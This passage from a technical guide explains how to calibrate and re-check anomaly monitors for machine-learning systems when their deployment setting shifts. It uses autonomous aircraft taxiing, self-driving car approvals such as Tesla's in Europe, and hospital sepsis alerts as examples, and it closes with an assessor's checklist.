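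The fault definition and the fallback can fail even if the monitor catches every fault. An operator can often tell which assumption failed by checking whether each incident involved a fault and whether the alarm sounded. If the alarm sounded in time and the aircraft still left the runway, the fallback is the likely cause. If an incident involved neither a fault nor an alarm, the definition leaves out something harmful. If there was a fault but no alarm, the threshold may be too high for current conditions, although one such case is weak evidence because the claim allows for some misses.

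This sorting requires the aircraft's true position, which an aircraft in service may not record accurately enough. The airline could leave the trial instruments on a few of its aircraft. Without those instruments, it will learn about a missed fault only if the fault causes harm, and many missed faults cause no harm.

### The penalty for unfamiliar faults

The bound that Sinha and colleagues prove has a term for differences between trials and deployment:

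miss rate ≤ ε + 1/(*M* + 1) + TV(faults in the trials, faults in service)

TV is the total variation distance. Suppose 10% of the faults in service come from scratched lenses, which the trials never included, and the other 90% have the same mix as in the trials. The probability that a fault comes from a scratched lens then differs by 0.1 between the trials and service. No other event's probability differs by more, so the distance is 0.1, and a 5% bound becomes 15%.

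The true miss rate can come close to that. If the monitor misses every scratched-lens fault and 5% of the others, it misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of faults. If scratches raise the anomaly score as much as rain does, the miss rate stays at 5%. The bound has to allow for both possibilities because the trials contain no information about scratches.

The bound is more pessimistic when the faults are familiar and only their proportions change. Suppose snow caused 10% of the faults in the trials and causes 30% in service. The distance is 0.2, so the bound rises to 25%. But snow faults have become three times as common, and the rest less common. If the faults of each kind are otherwise the same as before, no group of faults can have become more than three times as common, so the miss rate can't exceed 15%.

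The distance depends only on differences between faults. If the aircraft flies on more sunny days but the faults that occur are the same as before, the distance is zero.

A few trials usually aren't enough to measure the distance. Before release, the airline has no faults from service to compare with. After release, if it saw 30 faults and none involved a scratched lens, scratched lenses could still be causing almost 10% of faults. To be 95% confident that an unseen kind makes up less than 1% of faults, the airline would need about 300 faults from service, and it could then calibrate on those instead.

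Comparing the two sets of scores directly gives a misleading answer. If a team takes two samples of 30 scores from the same distribution and sorts them into ten equally likely bins, the measured distance between the samples will typically be about 0.3. If the team compared whole images instead of scores, the measured distance would be 1, because no image from the trials would recur exactly in deployment.

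### Reweighting the trials

If the airline knows how conditions have changed, it can give more weight to the trials that resemble current operations. Ryan Tibshirani and three co-authors showed in 2019 how to do this without losing the conformal guarantee. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, summarize the method and extend it. Each recorded case gets a weight equal to its likelihood ratio:

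*w*(*x*) = probability of input *x* in service / probability of input *x* in the trials

In the example with snow, each recorded snow fault gets a weight of 30%/10% = 3, and every other fault gets 70%/90% = 0.78. To set an alarm threshold, the team lists the faults from the lowest score to the highest. The threshold can be the *k*-th lowest score if

(*w*_new + *w*_1 + … + *w*_(*k*−1)) / (*w*_new + *w*_1 + … + *w*_*M*) ≤ *r*

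where *r* is the limit on the miss rate and *w*_new is the weight for the conditions of the current run. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule, *k*/(*M* + 1) ≤ *r*.

Reweighting makes the data less informative, because a few heavy cases now determine the result. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, uses to judge whether weights are trustworthy:

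effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The table applies this formula to 100 recorded faults when snow causes 30% of the faults in service.

| Snow faults among the 100 | Weight of each | Weight of each other fault | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.78 | 69 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.74 | 43 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.71 | 20 |

With only five snow faults in the trials, a new one has a weight of 6 out of a total of 106, or 5.7%. That alone exceeds a 5% limit, so the monitor has to sound the alarm on every snowy run. With none, computing the ratio would require dividing by zero, so reweighting can't help.

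The method also assumes a covariate shift, so it isn't valid for a model that judges distance from the aiming point markings.

If the airline has pictures from service but no truth data for them, it can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell service pictures from trial pictures. Suppose the classifier learns from equal numbers of both and gives a trial picture a 75% probability of coming from service. That picture's weight is then 0.75/0.25 = 3.

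Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Yoo and colleagues prove that the permitted error rate rises by half the average absolute error in the weights. Suppose the airline estimates that snow causes 20% of faults when the true figure is 30%. Its weights are then 2 and 0.89 instead of 3 and 0.78, and the permitted error rate rises by ½ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11), or about 10 percentage points. This equals the total variation distance between the assumed mix and the real one. Reweighting therefore replaces the mismatch between trials and service with a mismatch between estimated and real service, which is worthwhile if the estimate comes from years of climate records but not if it is a guess.

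### Allowing for any shift up to a chosen size

A team that can't predict how conditions will change may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the change. Robust conformal prediction sets a margin or threshold that remains valid for every shift up to that size. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write the robust margin as the ordinary margin plus an allowance whose form depends on how the team measures a shift.

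One way to measure a shift uses two numbers. Up to a share ρ of runs may be of a completely new kind, and in the remaining runs the error may be up to *s* larger than in the trials. The margin is then

robust margin = (1 − δ + ρ) quantile of the trial errors + *s*

where δ is the permitted error rate. With 99 trials and δ = 5%, the ordinary margin is the 95th-smallest error. If the team allows for 2% of new kinds of run and 0.2 metres of extra error, the margin becomes the 97th-smallest error plus 0.2 metres.

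An alarm threshold moves down instead. With 99 recorded faults, a 5% limit on misses normally puts the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Allowing for new kinds of fault to make up 2% of the total lowers it to the third-lowest, and the team also subtracts an allowance for faults whose scores have fallen. If new kinds could make up 5% of faults or more, they use up the whole limit, and the only valid monitor is one that always sounds the alarm. So this method can't produce a useful monitor with a 5% limit in the case of the scratched lenses, which caused 10% of faults.

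This protection has a drawback on every run, even if the shift never happens. The team also has to choose the size of the shift, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge nobody can know without prior knowledge. They suggest treating it as a safety setting, as engineers do in other kinds of robust control, or estimating it from data. The airline could estimate it from its own history by calibrating at one group of American airports, testing at another, and recording how far the errors moved. However, the shift from America to Europe could be larger than any shift in that history.

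### Updating the margin in service

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the margin after every run:

α_(*t*+1) = α_*t* + γ(α − *e*_*t*)

Here α is the target error rate, α_*t* is the rate used to compute the margin for run *t*, and γ is a small step size. The value of *e*_*t* is 1 if the true error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers α_*t* by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next margin. Each success raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when there are 19 successes for every failure.

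The long-run error rate must approach the target. If failures keep occurring, α_*t* eventually falls to zero, and the margin becomes infinitely wide until α_*t* rises above zero again. Because α_*t* can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the total imbalance between failures and successes is limited. If α_*t* starts at 5%, the average error rate after *T* runs is within 0.96/(0.01*T*) of the target, which is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 runs and about one point after 10,000.

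This guarantee holds however the weather changes, but only for the average over time. A system could reach its 5% average by failing throughout one stormy fortnight and never during the rest of the year. It could even use an infinite margin on 95% of runs and no margin on the other 5%. Rahaman and colleagues similarly criticize average guarantees for not ensuring safety at each moment.

The method also requires feedback after each run on whether the margin was wide enough. For a car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, this feedback is available one second later, but for an aircraft with no accurate position record, it is never available. Feedback is even harder to get for alarm thresholds, because misses can only be observed when faults occur, and an early alarm may stop the aircraft before the fault occurs. An airline that records 100 faults a year would need 100 years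 to collect 10,000.

### Calibrating without trials in the new setting

Trials are expensive, so several researchers have tried to calibrate for a new setting using data from elsewhere. Doula proves a limit on what such methods can do. Suppose a method has labelled examples from the old setting but only unlabelled inputs from the new one. For each new input, it must give a list of labels that includes the right one 90% of the time, whatever the relationship between inputs and labels. In the worst case, its lists must contain at least 90% of all possible labels on average. With 100 classes, that means listing at least 90 on average, which is no better than picking 90 at random. A method can do better only by assuming some connection between the old and new settings. The four methods below assume different connections.

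**Matched pairs of images.** Doula's own method handles a change of sensor. It trains a network to convert old images into the new style, using pairs of unlabelled images that show the same scene through the old and new sensors. The team then calibrates on converted images whose labels it already knows.

The conversion is never perfect, so the method compares the classifier's confidence on converted images with its confidence on real images from the new sensor. It then lowers the permitted error rate by the largest gap between the two distributions plus an allowance for chance. If the permitted rate is 10% and the gap and allowance total 3%, the team calibrates for 7%.

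Doula tested the method on two standard collections of photographs with added blur, noise or changes in lighting. Across 328 combinations of settings, which also included satellite images, calibrating on converted images alone missed the target by more than one percentage point in 11 cases. In those cases, the lists contained the right label 87.9% of the time on average. The correction raised this average to 97.8% and brought all 11 cases up to the target, but it made the lists 1.82 times as long. The lists were long even with direct calibration on labelled images from the new setting, when a typical list for the 100-class collection had about 37 labels.

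A change from radar to colour satellite images was more difficult. The measured gap was 32%, far more than the permitted error rate of 10%. The corrected lists still contained the right label over 99% of the time, but the theorem guarantees at most 68% with a gap that large. The theorem also assumes that any loss of accuracy, beyond a small allowance, is reflected in the classifier's confidence. A classifier that is confidently wrong about the new images would violate this assumption.

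An airline that replaces its cameras could easily collect such pairs by mounting the old and new cameras on one aircraft. It couldn't collect them for the move to Europe, because no European runway has an identical American counterpart.

**Weights from a description of the setting.** Yoo and colleagues study programs that manage mobile phone networks. One program identifies the type of traffic a phone produces. The network's controller has the phone's approximate location (a campus or a residential area) and whether its user is stationary, walking or driving. If the controller has never recorded data for a particular combination of location and movement, it can't compute the likelihood ratio directly.

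They learn how the ratio depends on the description by training a network on many pairs of past settings to classify which of the two an input came from. The network also receives the descriptions of both settings, so it can estimate the ratio for a setting for which only a description is available. In one of their three applications, decoding radio signals under interference, the right answer for a given signal also depends on the setting, which violates the covariate shift assumption. They report that the method remained effective there.

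They also combine results from several past settings by majority vote, which can double the permitted error rate. For runways, the description might include latitude, rainfall and the style of markings. If every airport in its data had American markings, the network could learn the effect of rainfall but not that of European markings.

**Synthetic errors.** Rahaman and colleagues simulate a car that plans its path around two other moving agents. The car observes how fast the others are drifting sideways, and a diffusion model (a network that generates new data resembling its training data) produces artificial prediction errors for that rate of drift. The car computes its margin from these errors and widens it to allow for flaws in the diffusion model.

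The experiments used ten environments with gradually changing behaviour. The generator was trained on five and tested on all ten. When the car planned its whole path at the start, a margin based on old data from one environment led to frequent collisions, and margins based on synthetic errors without the extra allowance led to some. With the allowance, the car was almost always safe, and the margins met their 90% target in every environment. Collisions were less frequent when the car could replan as it went, even with margins that were too small.

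Four of the five new environments lay between environments that the generator had learned from, so this was mostly a test of interpolation. The 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors used in each calculation are not equivalent to that many trials, because a generator trained on five environments can produce any number of examples without adding information about a sixth. The method still needs some recorded data, from the new setting or its nearest neighbours, to estimate the extra allowance.

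*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) calibrates a model that predicts a robot's next position and speed. The model works on normal floors, but the robot moves further than predicted on slippery ones. The method groups the calibration data by the robot's speed, the command it received and a camera view of the ground ahead. Each group gets its own margin of error, so the robot can use a wide margin on ice it has never crossed if it has crossed similar ice elsewhere.

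They tested this in simulation on four maps, using data from three maps to calibrate for the fourth. The table shows how often the margin contained the robot's true next state, given as a range across the four maps. The target was 90%.

| Method | Uses data from the tested map | Normal floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | No | 90% | 6% |
| One margin for everything | Yes | 100% | 62–72% |
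| Margins by position, speed and command | Yes | 91% | 93–94% |
| Margins by speed and command | No | 100% | 89–91% |
| Margins by speed, command and camera view | No | 91% | 91–94% |

The single margin failed on slippery floors, even though it used data from the same map, because its 90% was an average over both kinds of floor. With the camera view, the robot did as well on an unknown map as a rival method did with data from that map, and it completed all 30 planning runs on each map without a collision. Without the camera view, the margins on normal floors were so wide that the prediction region was typically about 60 times larger than necessary.

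The result depends on ice being equally slippery everywhere, and the simulation was designed that way. The camera labels were also perfect. The guarantee covers only one step ahead. The robot needed no data from the new map, but it used between 176,000 and 242,000 recorded moves from the other maps.

All four methods deal with new settings that consist mostly of things that occurred in the old ones. They could help an airline that knows how its model behaves in rain and on wet concrete and wants a cautious starting threshold for a rainy airport. They can't replace trials for a feature that was never in the old data, such as a new style of marking.

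### Detecting a shift after release

The system already computes an anomaly score for every picture, so the easiest way to check a released system is to compare its scores with those from the trials. If the highest score in a run exceeded some level in 10% of the trials, but starts to exceed it in 20% of runs after release, something has changed.

The imaginary gambler from the acceptance trials can test for such a change after every run by betting that high scores have become more common. As before, reaching $20 signals a change. The table shows roughly how long it takes to detect each change with the best stakes for it.

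| Share of runs with a high score after the change | Runs until detection |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1,400 |
| 20% | 67 |
| 50% | 6 |

In practice, detection usually takes longer because nobody knows the size of the change in advance. A gambler who has bet through months of stable operation will also have lost most of the money before the change comes. The team can restart the bet with $1 whenever the total falls below that, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with time, so the team should also set a target higher than $20.

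A single score may not register every change in the pictures. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and others, 2023) proposes a more flexible approach, in which a network predicts which of two observations is more recent. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than guessing, so accuracy clearly above 50% means the data have shifted. Nobody has to specify in advance what kind of change to look for. The gambler, applied to these predictions, would detect a shift after about 23 independent comparisons if the network is right 75% of the time, and after about 150 if it is right 60% of the time.

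Ordinary changes in weather can trigger both kinds of test. After a dry month, a rainy week makes recent pictures easy to distinguish from earlier ones, even if the year's overall mix of weather matches that of the trials. The airline can reduce these alarms by comparing rainy runs with earlier rainy runs, and winter runs with earlier winter runs.

A more serious weakness is that a test based on scores may not detect the most dangerous shifts. If the autoencoder gives normal scores to a new kind of fault, the scores in service will match those from the trials while the miss rate rises. Only truth data can reveal this, which is another reason to keep taking accurate position measurements on some aircraft.

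Checking misses directly is slower. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 15%, the gambler needs about 43 faults to detect it, which takes about 430 measured runs if one run in ten has a fault. By then, the aircraft being measured will have had about six undetected faults, and the rest of the fleet will have had more. An airline should use both checks, because checking scores is faster but truth data can reveal faults that scores can't.

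### Responding to a shift alarm

An alarm about a shift needs a different response from an alarm during a run, because stopping one aircraft doesn't help if the threshold is wrong for the whole fleet. The airline should decide before release who has the authority to restrict operations, because the evidence will often be ambiguous and the pressure to keep flying will be strong.

The first step is to reduce the risk while the cause is unknown. If the change affects only certain airports or weather, the airline can suspend automatic taxiing under those conditions. Elsewhere, pilots can supervise the system or steer themselves. Lowering the alarm threshold also reduces the risk. Raising it, which staff may be tempted to do when a shift causes frequent alarms, would make the alarms less frequent without any evidence that the model is right.

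Next, the airline should look for a cause it can reverse. The maintenance records may show a dirty lens, a new camera or a software update, and cleaning the lens or undoing the update may restore the conditions of the trials. The airline should confirm that the fix worked with measured runs, because the scores can return to normal while the errors remain.

If the world has changed since the trials, the fix depends on the kind of change. If familiar conditions have become more common, the airline can reweight the old trials. If staff can recognize the change without the model's help, as with a new marking at two airports, they can exclude those airports. Otherwise, the airline has to run new trials, with a pilot ready to take over, until it has collected as many faults as a first calibration would need.

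Adding the new faults to the old ones doesn't shorten this by much. Suppose the airline has 59 old faults and 10 new ones, and sets the threshold at the lowest score of all 69. Only the 10 new faults support a guarantee for the changed conditions, and they limit the average miss rate to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

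## Judging the evidence in aviation, road transport and medicine

An airline that has collected new faults and reset its threshold still has to convince a regulator who did not observe the trials. A carmaker entering a new country and a company selling a risk model to another hospital have the same task. A small calibration set helps most in medicine, where the outcome is common and a doctor makes the final decision, and least in aviation, where the permitted failure rates are too low to observe in trials.

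### What aviation regulators require

EASA is still writing its rules for machine learning. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with one (Level 2). A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. An aircraft that taxis under a pilot's supervision might count as Level 2, but one that taxis unsupervised probably goes beyond both.

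According to EASA's website, the proposal responds to a section of the EU's AI Act. Among other things, that section requires training, validation and test data to reflect the geographical setting where the system will operate, as far as the system's purpose makes this necessary. A team with an American runway model could argue that its European trials count as test data, but its training data would still be American, even if its monitor were well calibrated.

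Applicants can meanwhile work from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper in its second issue. EASA expects them to define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor whether the system stays inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define that domain for a neural network, so an assessor can't assume that two applicants defined their domains in the same way.

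"Representative" can mean two things here. Trials drawn at random from a year's schedule contain each condition about as often as it will occur, as the ranking argument requires. Data chosen to cover the whole domain include every permitted combination of conditions, which helps a regulator looking for gaps. A small set can't do both. A domain with five factors at three levels each has 243 combinations, and most of the 720 calibration runs in the trial protocol would fall in the common ones, leaving many others with no runs.

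*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) reports a gap of this kind in a simulated taxiing system much like the one in the running example. One training set came from ordinary drives down the runway, so it had no examples of an aircraft entering the runway halfway along. Plotting the camera's position for every picture revealed the gap.

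The main objectives in EASA's first guidance fall under five headings: the concept of operations, safety assessment, data management, learning management and risk mitigation. Calibration trials supply evidence for data management and risk mitigation but little for the other three. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to the same guidance, so applicants in Britain can expect similar questions.

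In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses. A pre-trained model with a fixed threshold is learned AI. A margin that adjusts after every run, like the one Gibbs and Candès proposed, is harder to classify, because the model stays fixed while the system's behaviour changes.

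Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. If an applicant claims to follow the standard before it is published, the assessor should ask which draft they followed.

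The published standard ASTM F3269 already covers the monitor. As He and Schumann describe it, the standard treats a neural network's output as untrustworthy. A monitor made of conventional software, which its builders certify separately, watches the network and switches to a proven fallback when necessary.

The taxiing study by Sinha and colleagues has a similar layout, but its anomaly score comes from an autoencoder, which is also a neural network. An assessor who followed this standard would have to examine the autoencoder as closely as the model. Ordinary code can measure the simpler signals that He and Schumann suggest, such as the time of day and the fuzziness of the image. Their monitor uses such signals to choose between two networks. One performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt.

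### A 5% miss rate and aviation's targets

A 5% miss rate looks hopeless beside a target of one failure in a billion flight hours, but the two figures measure different things. The miss rate is a share of faults, while aviation's targets limit harmful events per flight hour. To compare them, an assessor needs to know how often faults occur and how often something else prevents the harm:

harmful events per flight hour = faults per flight hour × miss rate × share of missed faults that nothing else stops

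European and American guidance for large aeroplanes sets a maximum failure rate for each level of severity. A "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. The table assumes one taxi run per flight hour and a 5% miss rate. Its last three columns give the largest allowable share of missed faults that the other safeguards also fail to stop.

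| Model faults | Missed faults per flight hour | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 runs | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 1 in 2 million | All | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |

Which column applies depends on what a missed fault leads to. Rolling onto the grass at 18 kilometres an hour might be a major failure, whereas rolling into the path of a departing aircraft could be catastrophic.

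Suppose the model has a fault in one run out of 1,000, and the safety assessment classes the outcome as hazardous. The other safeguards must then let through no more than one missed fault in 500. The system just meets the target if one missed fault in five would take the aircraft off the runway and a supervising pilot fails to correct one in 100 of those.

If half of the missed faults happen in fog, where the pilot fails to correct one in five, the pilot's average failure rate is 10.5% and harmful events are about ten times too frequent. An applicant who multiplies the failure rates of safeguards together should therefore show that each safeguard works in the conditions in which the model fails.

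The same calculation should include false alarms. If the monitor brakes needlessly in one run out of ten, and one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a hazardous event, false alarms alone cause one hazardous event per 100,000 flight hours, which is 100 times the limit.

A small calibration set therefore can't show by itself that a system meets an aviation target. It can supply the miss rate for the calculation, but the applicant needs separate evidence for everything else. Boeing hasn't published a miss rate from its automated taxi tests.

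### Rules for cars in a new country

In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The evidence the authority needs depends on whether the driver remains responsible.

With driver assistance, the driver is always responsible. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that help to steer and control speed. If such a system starts a manoeuvre, it must be designed to follow national traffic rules. The regulation says that full compliance may not be achievable because the rules vary so much between countries, and it treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation. The evidence comes from an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of systems in use.

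The wording of each requirement determines how strong the evidence has to be. If the system "shall" do something, it has to succeed in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, it is allowed to fail in some circumstances. If it "shall be designed to" do something, the assessor mainly examines the design. A 5% miss rate might therefore be acceptable under a "shall aim to" requirement but not under a plain "shall".

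*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 2026, applies to self-driving vehicles in the EU. As originally adopted, it covered vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. These vehicles must not pose a greater overall risk than human-driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. Each member state keeps the right to regulate where and how they operate, so an approved shuttle may still need permission in another country.

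A broader UN regulation on automated driving is close to taking effect. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July 2026, and countries will have adopted it by early 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Manufacturers will have to show that their automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do this through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or an appointed assessor reviews. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting performance after release (UN News, 2026). UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the drafters relied more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail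 tests.

The drafters have also debated what a move to a new area means for the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal from SAE on this point. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026), WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed changing guidance that referred to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". It wanted the text to include traffic density, new types of moving object and traffic behaviour, and pointed out that an operational design domain doesn't define traffic behaviour.

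The written domains for two cities can list the same roads, weather and speed limits, even though cyclists in one city pass much closer to turning cars. An assessor who compared only the written domains would miss the difference. A few dozen trials would probably reveal it, because it would affect so many journeys.

The United States has no equivalent approval step, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on a companion UN text. Each participating country would decide whether to adopt all or part of it, or explain why it couldn't.

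A small calibration set could support one claim within a safety case, such as how reliably a vehicle detects that it has left its permitted conditions. Comparing the vehicle with a careful human driver depends on crash rates, and crashes are too rare to measure in a few hundred runs.

### Tesla's move to Europe

The move of Tesla's supervised driving system from the United States to Europe is well documented. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system as driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and later renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

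Tesla did more than calibrate a fixed model. RDW stresses that Tesla's European and American cars run different software and that the versions are not comparable. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* reports that the American version has driving modes called "Hurry" and "Mad Max" that the European one lacks. Tesla may have retrained the model, changed the software around it, or both. An assessor shouldn't count the American mileage as evidence for the European version without knowing what stayed the same.

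The system also needed exemptions from the existing rules. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation from the Dutch authority, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that end-to-end systems sometimes can't practically meet fixed limits, and that testers may be unable to repeat a test exactly. In these systems, one large model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. European law allows an exemption if the manufacturer presents test results that prove at least equivalent safety. The approval covers one member state at first, and the exemptions must be reviewed again when the software is updated.

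Much of the public evidence comes from RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that did not, using data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It also did more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, some in extreme weather.

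The explanation doesn't give the number of failures in those runs or describe how the testers chose the runs. If 1,000 independent runs had produced no failures, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.3% per run, but outsiders can't tell whether that calculation applies. RDW says it can't always publish details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information.

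After the approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If the count is complete, we can be 95% confident that such incidents occur less than once in eight million kilometres. However, the authority doesn't define a relevant incident in its explanation. If it means a death, the result shows very little, because at the American death rate used in the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause only about 0.16 deaths over that distance. The figure also applies to the system together with an attentive driver.

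The authority published it in June, two months after the approval, so those kilometres include no winter driving. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that regulators' emails had raised concerns about icy roads, speeding and drivers' ability to get around features that prevent phone use. A Finnish assessor would want to know how many of the earlier test runs took place on ice, or to arrange new runs on ice.

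(Concerns in emails aren't findings. EVwire's *Denmark debunks Reuters media skeptical about FSD* quotes the Danish road authority as denying that it had expressed any opinion, positive or negative, about the approval.)

The conclusion of the Dutch authority, RDW, depends heavily on driver monitoring. In April, RDW credited this monitoring with making the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe", which requires less evidence.

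A driver monitor has a miss rate too, and 59 recorded episodes of distraction could in principle support a 5% limit on that rate with 95% confidence. But volunteers who look away when a tester asks them to don't represent drivers who are trying to fool the camera well. UNECE also acknowledges that current systems can't directly detect drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else.

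More trials wouldn't resolve every objection. Sweden's transport administration objected to a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Tesla agreed with Germany to cap the excess at 10%, down from as much as 50%. The car is designed to speed in this way, so regulators have to decide whether to allow it.

Tesla's forecasts should be treated separately from the regulators' decisions. In April, according to The Next Web (2026), Tesla expected Germany, France and Italy to recognize the Dutch approval within four to eight weeks and aimed for EU-wide availability by summer. By late November, the rollout had begun in Italy, but neither Germany nor France had approved the system nationally.

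Around a dozen countries have recognized the approval, according to RTTNews' *EU Delays Vote On Tesla's Assisted Driving System To December 15* (2026). EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The responsible committee was due to discuss it on 15 December. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that a rejection would also invalidate the national approvals.

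For now, the Dutch authority requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. This makes it easier to notice a change in performance, especially after a software update or during the first winter.

### Local validation in hospitals

Hospitals can get more from a small calibration set than carmakers or airlines can, because the events their models predict happen often. Hospitals may also have to judge the evidence themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device, but hospitals use some prediction tools that it hasn't reviewed.

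In December 2024, the FDA published guidance on "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The guidance allows changes to differ between clinical sites. A manufacturer could therefore propose a rule for setting the alert threshold at each hospital, with the number of cases and the calculation fixed in advance. It could also propose local retraining, but would then have to show that each retrained version still works.

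In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance. They recommend that hospitals find out how a vendor tested its AI tool, check whether those tests are relevant to their own patients, and monitor the tool after installing it.

In the sepsis studies, hospitals using the same model needed very different alert thresholds, which is why local checks matter. In 2016, Gary Collins and colleagues recommended testing a prediction model on data that include at least 100 patients who have the event, and ideally 200 or more. If 7% of hospitalizations involve sepsis, a hospital would need about 1,400 hospitalizations to collect 100 cases, which a large hospital may have within weeks.

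A hospital that wants to be 95% confident of catching at least 60% of sepsis cases can set its alert threshold at the 32nd-lowest score among 100 recorded cases. A monitor that might miss 40% of faults would be useless on a taxiing aircraft, but that miss rate may be acceptable on a ward, where doctors and nurses look for sepsis anyway, provided they don't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

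The hospital should collect these cases with the alerts hidden from staff, and repeat the check after changes such as a new laboratory machine or a different way of coding diagnoses.

Each recalibration carries a risk of setting a threshold that catches too few cases. If the hospital sets a new threshold from new cases every three months, each with 95% confidence, there is up to a 19% chance that at least one of the year's four thresholds catches too few. The hospital can reduce this risk by using more cases each time, or by changing the threshold only when there is clear evidence that it no longer works.

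### The assessor's checklist

These questions apply to all three sectors. If an answer is poor, the assessor doesn't always have to refuse approval and can instead approve fewer sites, require human supervision or set an expiry date.

1. Who drew the trials? Ask for the list of planned operations, the method of selection and a record of every cancelled run. If the applicant picked convenient sites or days, limit the approval to those conditions or ask for new trials.
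2. How many failures do the trials contain? Count separate failures, not kilometres, frames or runs, and ask how many occurred in each important condition. Fewer than 19 can't support a useful monitor with a 5% limit on misses, even on average.
3. Which guarantee does the applicant claim? Ask for one sentence that gives the limit, the confidence, the places and the period, and that states whether the limit applies to misses or false alarms and whether it is per fault, per run or per hour.
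4. What did the applicant change after the trials? Compare the software version, sensors, speed and threshold with the trial records. Retraining calls for a new calibration. Ask also how many scores, thresholds and earlier rounds of trials the applicant tried before reaching this result.
5. What happens when the monitor raises an alarm? Ask for a demonstration in the worst permitted conditions, such as braking on ice with traffic behind or alerting a night shift with few nurses. Find out how many needless alarms to expect, and who can stop the system if the monitor itself turns out to be wrong.
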